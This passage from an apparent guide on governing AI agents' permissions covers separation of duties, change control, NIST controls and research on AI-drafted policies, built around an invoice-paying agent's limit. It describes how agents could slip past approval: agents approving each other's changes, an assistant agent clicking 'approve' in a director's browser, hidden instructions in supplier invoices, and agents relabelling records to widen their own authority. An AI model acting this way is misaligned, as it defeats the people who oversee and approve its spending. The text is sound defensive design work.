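*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes this problem in a system that separates the agent that plans an action from the software that approves it, the software that carries it out, and an auditor. An early version checked only the description of an approved action, so someone could swap the file after approval. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file and making it valid for only one use. If the distributor does the same, the person who activates the change has nothing left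 to decide, so a third person adds little. Otherwise, the activator should be someone other than the author and should compare the live version with the approved one.

### The NIST controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards that includes these principles. Under control AC-5, an organization identifies and documents the duties it needs to separate, and sets access rights to match. The organization chooses those duties, so the distributor would have to write down that drafting and approving an agent's limit are separate duties. NIST also advises against having the same people administer access rights and audit logs.

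Two optional NIST enhancements cover dual authorization, which means approval by two people. AC-3(2) requires it for privileged commands and other actions that the organization selects, such as loading a new policy into the payment service. An older version, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, makes an exception when an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety. The distributor could similarly let one person lower the limit or stop the agent, and require two people only to raise the limit.

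CM-5(4) requires dual authorization for changes to selected system components and information. At the distributor, these should include the supplier list as well as the limit. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* gives NIST's guidance that two qualified people approve and implement each change, and that both have the skill to tell whether it correctly implements what the organization approved. Two finance managers who cannot tell what the rule does would not meet that standard. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Open Security Architecture, which reproduces the catalogue, marks another CM-5 enhancement as part of NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, but not CM-5(4), so most organizations will have it only if they choose it.

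*Access Control and Segregation of Duties*, a guide to controlling AI agents at financial firms, applies the idea behind AC-5 to specific jobs. Developers create agents, reviewers review them, approvers approve them and release managers deploy them, while platform administrators only configure the platform. The guide requires no separation for personal agents. If a team shares an agent, someone other than its creator must approve it. For enterprise agents, four different people must create, review, approve and deploy. An agent that pays suppliers counts as an enterprise agent even if only one department uses it, because a mistake costs the whole company money.

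### A rule in the programming interface

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) built separation of duties into *ContextNest*, a system that manages the documents AI agents read. In their opening example, a procurement agent approves a vendor using a risk threshold that the company has already replaced. ContextNest marks each document version as draft or published and gives agents only published versions. The distributor could use it for the written payment policy, but the payment service would still have to enforce the limit.

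Each document has a steward, whom ContextNest finds by looking for an assignment to that document, then to its folder, then to one of its tags, and finally to the whole collection. A steward may be a viewer, an editor or a reviewer, and only reviewers can approve. Even a reviewer cannot publish a version they wrote:

`for every version v: publisher(v) ≠ author(v)`

This is dynamic separation, with approval and activation combined into one act. ContextNest enforces it in the programming interface, the set of commands that other software uses to change a document's status. The interface rejects a prohibited "publish" command, so an author or agent cannot bypass the rule by sending the command directly, as they could if the only safeguard were a missing button on the author's screen.

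The protection has several gaps. It applies only in "governed" mode, whereas by default ContextNest publishes new documents immediately. Switching to governed mode takes one line in a configuration file, and someone who can edit that file can presumably switch back. Stewards are assigned in another file, so anyone who can edit it can appoint a friendly reviewer. ContextNest also records only one author for each version. If the engineer and the manager write a policy together and only the engineer is recorded as its author, the manager can approve it.

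Other software that uses the same document format does not have to enforce the rule. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program reading the files from disk would see only whether each document is marked as a draft or as published. Someone who can edit the files directly could therefore mark their own draft as published. ContextNest's linked checksums are meant to reveal such edits later, but the same person could also rewrite the checksums.

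Sulpovar and colleagues tested how well agents retrieve current documents, but not whether anyone could bypass the approval rule. They also left agent identity to future work, so ContextNest can check that two accounts have different names but not that different people control them.

### When different accounts are not independent

Suppose the distributor's engineer runs one agent that drafts policy changes and another that reviews them, each with its own account. The author and the approver have different names, so the changes satisfy every constraint above that compares one author with one approver, even though the engineer can instruct both agents. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other".

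The constraint should therefore compare the people who control each account:

`no one controls both author(c) and approver(c)`

These include an agent's owners and anyone who can edit its instructions. GitHub, which hosts software projects, applies part of this rule to its coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a person asks Copilot for a pull request (a proposed code change), that person's approval does not count towards the number of approvals the project requires, so someone else has to approve it. In effect, GitHub treats the person who requested the change as an author.

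Copilot can also be the approver. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count. GitHub does not say in the announcement whether this includes changes that Copilot wrote. If it does, and a project requires only one approval, the engineer could ask Copilot to raise the limit and then approve the change, without a second person seeing it. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and the distributor should leave out the file with the limit. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone adds further changes, so the approval does not carry over to them.

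#### Shared credentials, models and prompts

If two agents share a credential, the access system records both under the same name. A check on user identity would then block every change that one drafts and the other approves, while a check on roles alone would allow them all. Saltzer and Schroeder called an identity that several people may use a "protection group". Nobody can tell from the log which of those people acted.

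Here the constraint has to compare both the credentials and who can use them. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires that an agent's credentials not be enough to approve high-risk changes. A second credential does not help if the same program can use both. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes an experimental system in which the roles are separate responsibilities but not independently secured services. It cautions that assigning credentials to different purposes does not prove that a holder cannot bypass the check. The distributor should keep the approval credential on a system that neither the drafting agent nor its operator can reach.

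Sharing a model creates a different problem. Zhou and Zhang note that tasks using the same model can have different identities and grants, so access rules can still keep them apart, but the same text may mislead both agents. If a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to treat the supplier as eligible for $25,000 payments, the drafting agent may follow it and the approving agent may then agree. Lee and Lee argue that the relevant identity is one of "class and adversary, not of instance". On this view, two agents count as one party if the same attacker can influence both.

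Software can compare model names, prompts and input sources, but it cannot easily determine whether two different models will make the same mistake. The safer rule for the invoice limit is to treat all AI approvals as advice and also require a person's approval.

#### Borrowed rights

Under dynamic separation, the finance director's deputy may hold both roles. If the deputy drafts a new limit and an assistant agent with the deputy's rights approves it, the names on the record differ but both rights came from one person. The constraint must compare the people whose authority the two actions used:

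`on_behalf_of(author(c)) ≠ on_behalf_of(approver(c))`

To check that the author, approver and activator of a change are separate, every log entry needs to name the person as well as the agent. Some checks miss the agent altogether. *Access Control and Segregation of Duties* warns that role checks based on security groups may not apply to service principals, which are software accounts that sign in without belonging to a user group. An audit of those groups could therefore miss a program that holds two roles meant to be separate. The guide recommends reviewing software accounts separately every quarter.

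*Context Kubernetes* (2026) requires at least as strict an approval for an agent's operation as for the same operation by its user, so users cannot avoid approval by delegating to an agent. It also reports that none of the agent platforms it surveyed enforces a separate channel for approvals. Without one, if the director's assistant agent can operate the browser in which the director approves changes, the agent can click "approve" itself. The system would record the director's name, so even a check that compares the people involved would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the director would need to confirm approvals with something the agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key.

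#### Administrators who can suspend the rule

The separation rule is itself a setting that can be changed. An engineer who administers a code repository might turn off the approval requirement, load the $25,000 limit, and turn the requirement back on. As with the safety question, a reviewer needs to check who can change rights as well as who holds them now. Saltzer and Schroeder would also check who can grant the power to change those rights, who controls that power, and so on.

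The constraint must therefore also compare the author with everyone who can change or suspend the rule:

`author(c) cannot change the separation rule that applies to c`

The distributor can move the rule to a level that the engineer does not administer. GitHub, for instance, lets an enterprise administrator keep Copilot's approvals off in every repository. But that administrator is then as unconstrained as the chief security officer in ARBAC97. It is therefore better to require two people for any change to the rule and to notify the finance director of each change.

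### Small teams, delay and review afterwards

Separating these roles takes people and time. A startup with one engineer cannot name separate authors, approvers and activators, and a larger company may have to wait for someone who is away. GitHub normally requires a person to approve the automated workflows that Copilot's changes would start. It lets administrators remove that step because it slows down testing, but acknowledges that the workflows may have access to secrets (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Sandhu expected people to get around controls that did not fit normal business.

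Some of the overhead of separating duties is avoidable. Sandhu would let a supervisor fill in for an absent clerk, provided the supervisor did not then approve the same voucher. Ferraiolo and Kuhn would restrict only certain actions, so authorizing a payment would be restricted but sending a suggestion to an administrator would not. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing agents only for decisions where human judgment changes the outcome. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026), in which one question takes 27 exchanges between components, allows components with similar security needs to run together rather than on separate machines, if their ownership and enforcement points remain distinct.

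Another, riskier shortcut of Sandhu's lets a clerk take over responsibility for preparing a voucher that a supervisor has prepared, so that the supervisor may approve it when no other supervisor is available. The record then has two names, but perhaps only one person has thought about the payment. If this shortcut is used for an agent's limit, the person who takes over as author should at least check the draft and be free to change it.

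The usual reply to the cost objection is to let one person make a change and have another review it afterwards. This is similar to what Saltzer and Schroeder called compromise recording, which works when knowing about a breach lets someone repair the harm. For example, an army that learns an enemy has seen its plan can make a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder found the idea less suited to computers, because a clever attacker may undo the visible damage and alter the records.

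Later review is good enough if the company can reverse the change's effects or afford the losses that build up before the review, and if the author can neither edit the log nor decide what the reviewer sees. The invoice limit usually fails the first condition, for the same reason that it suits contingent delegation poorly. Suppose the agent receives ten invoices a day between $5,000 and $25,000, worth $10,000 on average. With a weekly review, it could pay

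`10 invoices × $10,000 × 5 working days = $500,000`

before anyone noticed an unapproved change. Most of those invoices would probably be genuine, but no one would have checked them. A daily review reduces the amount to $100,000. If the payment service also held large payments for two days, the reviewer could cancel a false one before the money left, and later review might be enough.

A ten-person firm with one engineer could combine these approaches. The engineer could change read permissions without prior approval, and the owner could check the log every Friday. For payments, the firm could ask its bank to enforce a daily cap that only the owner can raise, which would keep the owner's approval outside the engineer's systems.

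## Taking a permission change from request to rollback

The distributor now knows who may write, approve and activate a new limit. It also needs change control, a process in which the finance director decides before the limit goes live and the change is recorded so that somebody can undo it later.

Three controls in NIST's catalogue cover most of it. Under CM-3, an organization decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal, documents the decision, carries out what it approved and keeps the records for a set time. CM-4 requires an analysis of security and privacy effects before anyone makes the change. CM-5 restricts who can get into a system to change it. For the invoice limit, the steps might look like this:

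| Step | What goes in | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Proposed limit, suppliers, reason, review date | Accounts-payable manager | Numbered request |
| Impact analysis | Draft rule, past invoices | Engineer and security administrator | Payments that would skip review; other checks affected |
| Approval | Draft rule and analysis | Finance director | Decision tied to the exact draft |
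| Testing | Approved draft, test invoices | Engineer | Test results |
| Activation | Approved and tested version | Security administrator | Version, time and person |
| Logging | Policy changes and payments | Payment service; finance director reviews | Change log and payment log |
| Rollback | Last good version | Security administrator | Reason, time and payments affected |

### From request to approval

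If the manager asks only to "let the agent handle bigger invoices", the engineer has to choose the suppliers and the amount, and will probably choose whatever is easiest to code. Requests can also stall. Under an optional part of CM-3, software notifies the approvers and highlights proposals that nobody has approved or rejected within a set time. This is useful because a manager who has heard nothing for three weeks may ask the engineer to make the change as a favor.

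CM-4 calls for people with the skill to judge how a change affects existing controls. If the distributor's agent pays invoices above $5,000 on its own, the most important effect is the loss of the clerks' informal checks, which is easy to miss. The clerks who review these invoices probably also notice duplicates and changed bank details, even if no policy tells them to. Whoever does the analysis should therefore ask the clerks what they catch, as well as count the invoices.

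The director should receive the analysis with the draft, because CM-3 requires the approver to consider the analysis explicitly and because a phrase in the request such as "trusted suppliers" can hide a broader rule. Lee and Lee, like Jing, tie each approval to the exact draft, and they also make the approval expire soon. The expiry would stop the engineer from activating a limit in July that the director approved in March, when the company had more cash.

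### Which payments a change newly allows

Running last quarter's invoices through a new rule shows its effect only on invoices like those the company has already received. Change-impact analysis instead compares the old and new policies to find every request on which they differ.

Suppose the director wants the agent to pay up to $25,000 to long-standing suppliers, and the engineer drafts this:

```
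Old policy:  approved and amount <= 5000

New policy:  (approved and amount <= 5000)
             or (long_standing and amount <= 25000)
```

A payment is newly allowed if the new policy permits it and the old one does not. For these two policies, that means:

```
long_standing and amount <= 25000 and (amount > 5000 or not approved)
```

The words "or not approved" reveal a mistake, which a few cases make clearer:

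| Supplier | Amount | Could the agent pay before? | Can it pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and long-standing | $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Approved and long-standing | $18,000 | No | Yes |
| Approved but new | $18,000 | No | No |
| Long-standing but no longer approved | $4,000 | No | Yes |
| Long-standing but no longer approved | $18,000 | No | Yes |

The draft lets the agent pay a supplier that the company dropped for sending false invoices, as long as the supplier still has its "long-standing" label. Last quarter's invoices might not expose this, because the dropped supplier may not have sent any. The engineer can fix the draft by adding "approved and" to the second condition. The only new payments it then allows are between $5,000 and $25,000 to approved, long-standing suppliers.

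Software can do this for policies that are too long to compare by hand. Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues described an early tool, Margrave, in 2005. It turns each policy into a decision diagram, a graph that tests one condition at a time and ends in a decision such as "permit" or "deny". It then combines the two diagrams into one whose endpoints give both policies' decisions. Each path ending in "deny before, permit after" describes a group of newly allowed requests, so Margrave does not have to try requests one by one.

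AWS designed Cedar, the policy language in AgentCore, to support similar analysis. Tools can translate two Cedar policies into logical formulas and have a solver search for a request that only the new policy allows. If the solver finds one, the engineer can show it to the director as an example. The same search can reveal a change that does nothing, such as a new $25,000 permit rule when a forbid rule still caps payments at $5,000. These tools compare only the policies, so they find no difference when somebody changes a label that a policy relies on, as Lee and Lee point out.

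### Testing, activation and rollback

NIST's optional enhancements include testing a change in an environment separate from the live system before completing it. The distributor could use a copy of the payment service that has no connection to the bank. The most informative test invoices fall just inside or just outside the rule, such as one for exactly $25,000, one for a cent more, and one from a supplier that lost its approval that morning. An invoice for £24,000 is also worth testing, since a badly written rule would treat it as $24,000. Tests can mislead if the copy differs from the live service, for example by having last month's supplier list. If the engineer edits the draft after a failed test, the director has to approve it again.

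The security administrator then loads the approved version. Under another CM-3 enhancement, software blocks any change until the required approvals arrive. NIST also mentions limiting changes to set times, called change windows. Activation can fail unnoticed, for example if one of two payment servers never loads the new policy. A CM-4 enhancement covers checking afterwards that the affected controls still work, so the administrator could send each server a test invoice for $25,001 and confirm that each invoice waits for a person.

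The change log should show who activated which version and when, and someone should read it. If the payment service also records the policy version with every payment, the company can later list every payment that a faulty rule let through. NIST suggests automatic responses to unauthorized changes, including sending alerts and halting some functions. At the distributor, a program could regularly compare the live limit with the last approved one and hold all payments above $5,000 if the two differ.

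NIST advises organizations to keep previous configurations and their documentation so they can restore them. According to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms at the regulator's workshops emphasized having comprehensive, well-tested rollback plans.

Rolling back to an old version can widen the agent's permissions. Suppose the update that raised the limit also removed a fraudulent supplier from the policy. Restoring the previous version would let the agent pay that supplier again. The administrator should run the same comparison on the rollback, or reverse only the line that caused the problem.

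### Policies kept as code

A company gets much of this record automatically if it keeps the policy as a text file in a version control system such as Git. Each saved change, called a commit, shows which lines changed, when, and under whose name. The name is weak evidence because Git lets people enter any name, so the company should also require digital signatures or keep the hosting service's login records.

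The distributor would have its payment service load the policy from a protected branch, which is a line of versions of the files that the hosting service lets people change only under set conditions. The engineer would propose the new limit in a pull request, and the hosting service would block the merge until the required reviewers approved. The company can name "code owners" for particular files and require their approval for any change. Packt's *Automate the infrastructure change process*, from a book on GitHub, recommends making a company's change advisory board the code owners of its configuration files, so that it approves changes in pull requests. At the distributor, the finance director would own the file with the limit. An automatic check could post the newly allowed payments next to the engineer's edit, so the director would not have to interpret the code.

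DORA's *Accelerate: State of DevOps* (2019), a report from a long-running research program on software delivery, suggests adding automated thresholds. Its example is a check that blocks even a reviewed change if releasing it would raise computing costs above a set amount. A similar check could reject any payment limit above $25,000, no matter who had approved it.

People can still bypass review, as happened in 2025 with the prompt for xAI's chatbot. The list of code owners is usually a file in the same repository, so the director should own that file too.

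### The Amazon Q compromise

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's AI coding assistant to the Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to a GitHub access token with an inappropriate scope in the project's automated build settings. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and it was automatically included in the release.

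The attacker wrote a change, and the release process activated it without an effective approval. CM-5 is meant to restrict this kind of access, and a company that applies it to people also has to apply it to the tokens its build software uses. The attacker made a syntax error that kept the code from running, which protected customers.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0, which prevented new installations but left the code on computers that already had it, so customers had to update those copies themselves. A company that let its code editors install updates automatically could have received the malicious code without anyone there approving a change or editing an agent's policy.

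### Changes outside the policy file

If a company's list of controlled changes under CM-3 covers only edits to the policy file, it will miss several other changes that affect what its agents do.

| Change | Possible effect | When to seek renewed approval |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent pays invoices that the old model would have queried | The new model pays any test invoice that the old one held |
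| Changed tool description | The model uses the tool at different times or for different purposes | The description, inputs or destination of the data changes |
| Widened credential | The agent can perform operations that the policy's author never considered | The credential gains any operation, data or extra time |
| New connected server | The agent gains several tools at once | The company adds a server, or a server adds a tool |

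The model uses tool descriptions to decide which tool to use and what to send it, but they are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. If the description of a currency converter changes to "use before every payment and include the supplier's bank details", the agent may start sending those details to the converter, even though the policy and the list of tools haven't changed.

To notice such changes, the distributor can pin the model version that the agent uses, save a copy of every tool description, and block a tool whose description no longer matches. OpenAI lets Codex administrators restrict which servers the agent may connect to. Codex then enables a server only if its name and its command or web address match an approved entry. This check blocks unapproved servers but does not block new tools on an approved server.

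Project files can have similar effects. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically.

Software suppliers often make changes without telling their customers. Most firms in the FCA's review did not effectively track changes by third parties, although such changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents that regulated firms reported in 2019. Participants suggested using contracts to require notice. The distributor could ask its model and tool suppliers for such terms, but it would still need its own checks for changes they forget to mention.

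Since no list will be complete, the distributor can check whether an unlisted change lets the agent do something new. It should also seek renewed approval when a change removes something the approver relied on, such as a clerk's check of bank details. If nobody can tell whether an edit widens a permission, Lee and Lee's design treats it as if it does and sends it to two approvers. Changes that clearly narrow a permission need only be recorded.

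### Emergency changes

Most emergencies call for taking permissions away, which anyone on duty should be able to do alone. Urgent requests to widen a permission deserve more suspicion. Suppose several clerks are out sick on a Friday, and a packaging supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless it receives $18,000 that day. The manager can approve that one invoice without raising the agent's limit.

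If dozens of invoices are waiting, a temporary rule may be justified. The distributor should name in advance the two people who can authorize one, such as the finance director and the security administrator, with a deputy for each. The rule should be narrow and contain its own end date:

```
allow if approved
  and supplier is on the emergency list
  and amount <= 20000
  and time < Monday 09:00
```

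The payment service then stops applying the rule on Monday morning, even if everybody has forgotten about it. A calendar reminder is less reliable because somebody still has to act on it. On Monday, someone who did not authorize the rule should check the payments it allowed and confirm that the usual limit is back. Unscheduled changes still fall under CM-3, so the company also needs to complete the record. If people keep renewing an emergency rule, they are making an ordinary change without following the usual process.

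Firms seem to differ in what they call an emergency. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes, but almost 20% at some firms. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. Staff may have taken extra care, but the FCA notes that an incident was sometimes already open for the problem, which could have hidden a new one. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends making the normal process fast enough to use in emergencies, which would also leave people fewer excuses to avoid it.

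### The delay before a withdrawal takes effect

An agent may keep a permission for a while after someone withdraws it. Software often caches a decision to save time, storing the answer and reusing it instead of checking again. Lee and Lee measured this delay in a test system for sharing trade data. They revoked an agreement while requests were arriving and recorded when the system first refused one.

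| How the system checked | First refusal | Requests allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 34 milliseconds | 0 |
| Cached decisions, kept for 5 seconds | 5.025 seconds | 99 |
| Cached decisions, kept for 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | 591 |
| Every action, without looking up revocations | None within 30 seconds | 439 |

Checking every action added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or about one second to a plan with 50 steps. A five-second cache almost eliminated this delay. These results come from a few runs on a test system, so another product will have different numbers, but the trade-off will be similar wherever software reuses old decisions.

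The system that never refused a request is more worrying. It checked the agreement before every action, but the software recorded revocations in a separate register, which the system did not check. An administrator could have seen a check in the log for every request and assumed that revocation worked. The distributor can find out whether it does by withdrawing a permission from a test agent and timing how long the agent can still use it.

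An extra 20 milliseconds matters little for a payment, so the payment service should check the current limit every time. A cache is more reasonable for reading a supplier's public catalog. Lee and Lee also point out that if the decision system goes down, a cache continues to allow actions until its stored answers expire. Some products take much longer to apply a change. OpenAI says Codex reads an updated device policy the next time it starts, so an administrator who withdraws a permission this way also needs to restart any running sessions. Payments already on their way to the bank need a separate cancellation.

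### Evidence on approval boards

Managers who find this process slow can cite research in their favor. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, delivered software better than teams that needed approval from an outside manager or change advisory board. Outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with fewer failed changes. Forsgren and colleagues called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book.

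The 2019 DORA report again found no evidence that requiring formal outside approval for significant changes reduced failures. Respondents whose organizations required it were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The report also found that more approvals went with larger and less frequent releases, which are riskier. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers, so a company that keeps its existing process may still benefit from explaining it.

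These surveys compare organizations at one point in time and cannot establish what caused the difference. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after problems with their software, so unreliable software may lead to heavy approval as well as result from it. Part of the result also follows from how performance is measured, because the measure includes speed and waiting for a board takes time. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who already favored these practices, wrote in the book's foreword that the surveys capture subjective perceptions. He also wondered how well the sample represented the industry, and wanted other teams to confirm the results by different methods. Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers some support from a separate study, in which sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates.

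The FCA studied firms' own records of more than a million changes made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some did not reject any all year. Staff may improve or drop weak proposals before a board sees them, but a board that never refuses anything still provides little assurance. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes are more complex, so the higher rate does not show that boards cause failures. The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents, which is a reason to improve approval instead of abandoning it.

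The main limitation of these studies for agent permissions is that they measure failure as disruption to a service. Paying a false invoice disrupts no service, so research on outages cannot settle how strictly a company should control an agent's authority to spend money.

The finance director also understands the financial risk, whereas members of the distant boards that DORA criticizes may not understand a change. DORA recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and would keep senior approval for business decisions that involve a trade-off in risk. Raising a payment limit is both a high-risk change and a business decision of this kind.

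The research is more persuasive about routine changes. Continuous Delivery (2010), a website about releasing software, notes that ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, lets companies approve standard changes in advance. The distributor could approve lowering a limit or removing a tool this way, and let a second engineer review wording changes that do not affect payments. The director would then see only changes that let the agent spend more, pay someone new or bypass an existing check.

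Automated checks will probably matter more as AI increases the number of changes. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI helps teams deliver more software but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) links that instability to weak automated testing, version control and feedback. These findings are about software in general, but a company whose agents draft twenty policy changes a day will need software to sort them before a finance director can review any of them properly.

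## AI systems that draft or review permissions

A language model can write a rule for the invoice agent in seconds, and could even write one for each invoice. Some researchers think organizations will have to let models write rules, because people cannot write them fast enough for agents that take on many kinds of tasks. Lee and Lee would let an agent draft a policy but never let it make the policy binding. Some coding agents come with an AI reviewer that approves or refuses individual actions in place of a person.

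### Policies written for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) argues that nobody who writes rules in advance can foresee every situation. Deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when the user wants a summary. A fixed rule therefore blocks too much in some situations and allows too much in others. Ideally, a security expert would write a new policy for each task, but that is impractical, so the paper's system, Conseca, has a language model write it.

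The distributor's $5,000 limit shows the attraction. It lets the agent pay any approved supplier up to $5,000 for any reason. If the current task is to pay one packaging supplier $4,180, a policy for that task could allow much less:

```
allow pay_invoice
  when supplier == "Northside Packaging" and amount == 4180
```

If another invoice contained a hidden instruction to pay a different approved supplier $4,900, this rule would stop the payment, but the fixed limit would not.

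Conseca's policy model reads the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and any information the developer has marked as trusted. It then writes constraints on each tool and explains each constraint in plain language. Ordinary code checks the agent's actions against these constraints. When a test user, Alice, asked for replies to urgent work emails, the model allowed only messages sent from Alice to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and banned all deletions.

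The policy model never receives the emails themselves, so an attacker cannot use them to change the policy. But the model also cannot plan for a task that depends on their contents, such as "do what my manager's email asks". For the invoice agent, the model would have to take the $4,180 figure from the purchase order, because a supplier wrote the invoice. Tsai and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires.

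The researchers tested a prototype on 20 invented file and email tasks. The agent completed 14 on average with no policy and 12 with Conseca, about the same as with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. When the researchers planted an email telling the agent to forward security messages, Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. The test was small, but it suggests that task-specific policies can be much stricter than a permissive fixed policy without making the agent much less useful.

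Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go further by letting a model revise the policy while the agent works. They tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. With GPT-4o, an old model, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense, 2.5% with only the initial policy, and 1.0% with revisions. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

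Another system, MiniScope, relies more on calculation. Online services often divide access into scopes, such as "read contacts", and some scopes include others. MiniScope uses these relationships to find the set of permissions that covers an agent's plan with the lowest total sensitivity score. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether there is only one best set. Suppose the invoice agent could confirm a bank account number from either the supplier contracts or the payment history. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on their scores, and whoever sets the scores is writing part of the policy.

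Models also make mistakes about which permissions a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out necessary permissions and granted unused or sensitive ones, so making a model more cautious would not correct the problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports a related weakness in how agents choose tools. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excess privileges more than 30% of the time. A request can also be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader policy than the user intended.

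The risk grows once the agent has read something an outsider wrote. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats changing a policy safely at that point as an open problem. One option is to clear the agent's context and derive the policy again, but then the agent loses what it has learned.

### Drafting a policy and making it binding

Conseca lets developers ask the user to approve each policy, but doesn't require them to. Without that step, the model's draft takes effect as soon as the model writes it. Lee and Lee object to this kind of arrangement because of the danger they call the authorship hazard, in which agents write the rules that bind them.

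One agent can draft the permissions that restrict another. In the trade-data system that Lee and Lee studied, an agent reads a company's records and drafts a policy that restricts its customers' agents. A customer could plant an instruction in those records to get looser rules. The distributor would face the same risk if it had an agent draft payment rules from past invoices, since suppliers wrote those invoices.

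Lee and Lee examined four systems that use language models to write access policies or the data definitions behind them. The developers measured the quality of the output, but none described a step for deciding whether that output could take effect. In a newer system, ActGov, an administrator confirms the policies a model proposes. In its fully automated version, no administrator confirms them, and the model that writes the policies also works under them.

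An agent can affect a policy by putting it into force itself (the authorization channel) or by writing a draft that a person reads and approves (the influence channel). A company can close the authorization channel by giving agents no way to publish policies, but the influence channel stays open as long as the company uses agents' drafts.

Lee and Lee's proof about agents that cannot publish, Proposition 1, covers the authorization channel. At the distributor, its four conditions would be:

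1. The agent has no command for putting a new limit into force.
2. The payment service accepts a new limit only with proof of approval from a separate approval service.
3. Nothing the agent does, in any order, can produce that proof.
4. The payment service always uses the limit it has stored, and ignores any limit that the agent includes in a request.

Together, these conditions stop the agent from changing the limit by itself. The third would fail if the agent could click "approve" in the finance director's browser.

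Lee and Lee call the proposition the "smaller half" of the system's security because it doesn't cover a director who approves the agent's draft without reading it closely.

They try to make the other half harder to exploit. The approver sees how the proposed version differs from the current one. A program flags changes that appear to widen anyone's authority and sends them to two approvers. Each approver may handle only a limited number of flagged changes in a given period.

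### An experiment with 90 edits

Lee and Lee wanted to find out how much a single edit could change and whether the program would flag it. They started with one agreement about certificates of origin, which state where goods were made. The agreement lets a customer's agent read trade facts and quantities for customs clearance, but not the declared value. Software must first remove the names of the exporter, the producer and the consignee, who receives the goods.

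They registered the design and analysis in advance, then made 90 separate edits to this agreement. For each edit, a program compared the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after the change. The requests combine seven parties, eight purposes and 6,152 choices of action and data. Seventy-five of the edits changed what somebody was authorized to do or weakened a duty, such as the duty to remove names.

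The checking program looks for six kinds of change in the policy text. Three of its rules can be read narrowly or broadly. For example, a rule that flags the removal of a prohibition could cover only deleting it, or also weakening it. The table shows how many of the edits that mattered the program missed under each reading.

| Kind of edit | Edits | Edits with an effect | Missed, narrow reading | Missed, broad reading |
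|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen a condition | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Remove, disable or narrow a duty | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Change who receives a permission | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Relax the limits on sub-agents | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reclassify a field | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | 39 | 6 |

Under the narrow reading, the program missed 33 of the 69 effective edits to the policy text. More than half of the missed edits made a prohibition cover fewer people, actions, purposes or fields. Narrowing a prohibition widens what an agent may do, though a hurried reader may mistake it for a restriction. Under the broad reading, the program caught all 69 effective edits but also flagged all 15 text edits that had no effect, compared with two under the narrow reading. Comparing the effects of two policies, as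 Margrave does, might avoid some of these false alarms, but Lee and Lee did not test that.

Both readings missed the six edits that only reclassified a field, because these edits leave the policy text unchanged. In one edit, the consignee's name moves from the class for identities to the class for public trade facts, which would look to an approver like a corrected label. The system then allows 80 requests that it previously refused. The software still removes identities, but from two fields instead of three, and no record shows the reduction.

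An agent that keeps the distributor's supplier records could similarly raise a supplier's limit by proposing the label "long-standing" after three paid invoices.

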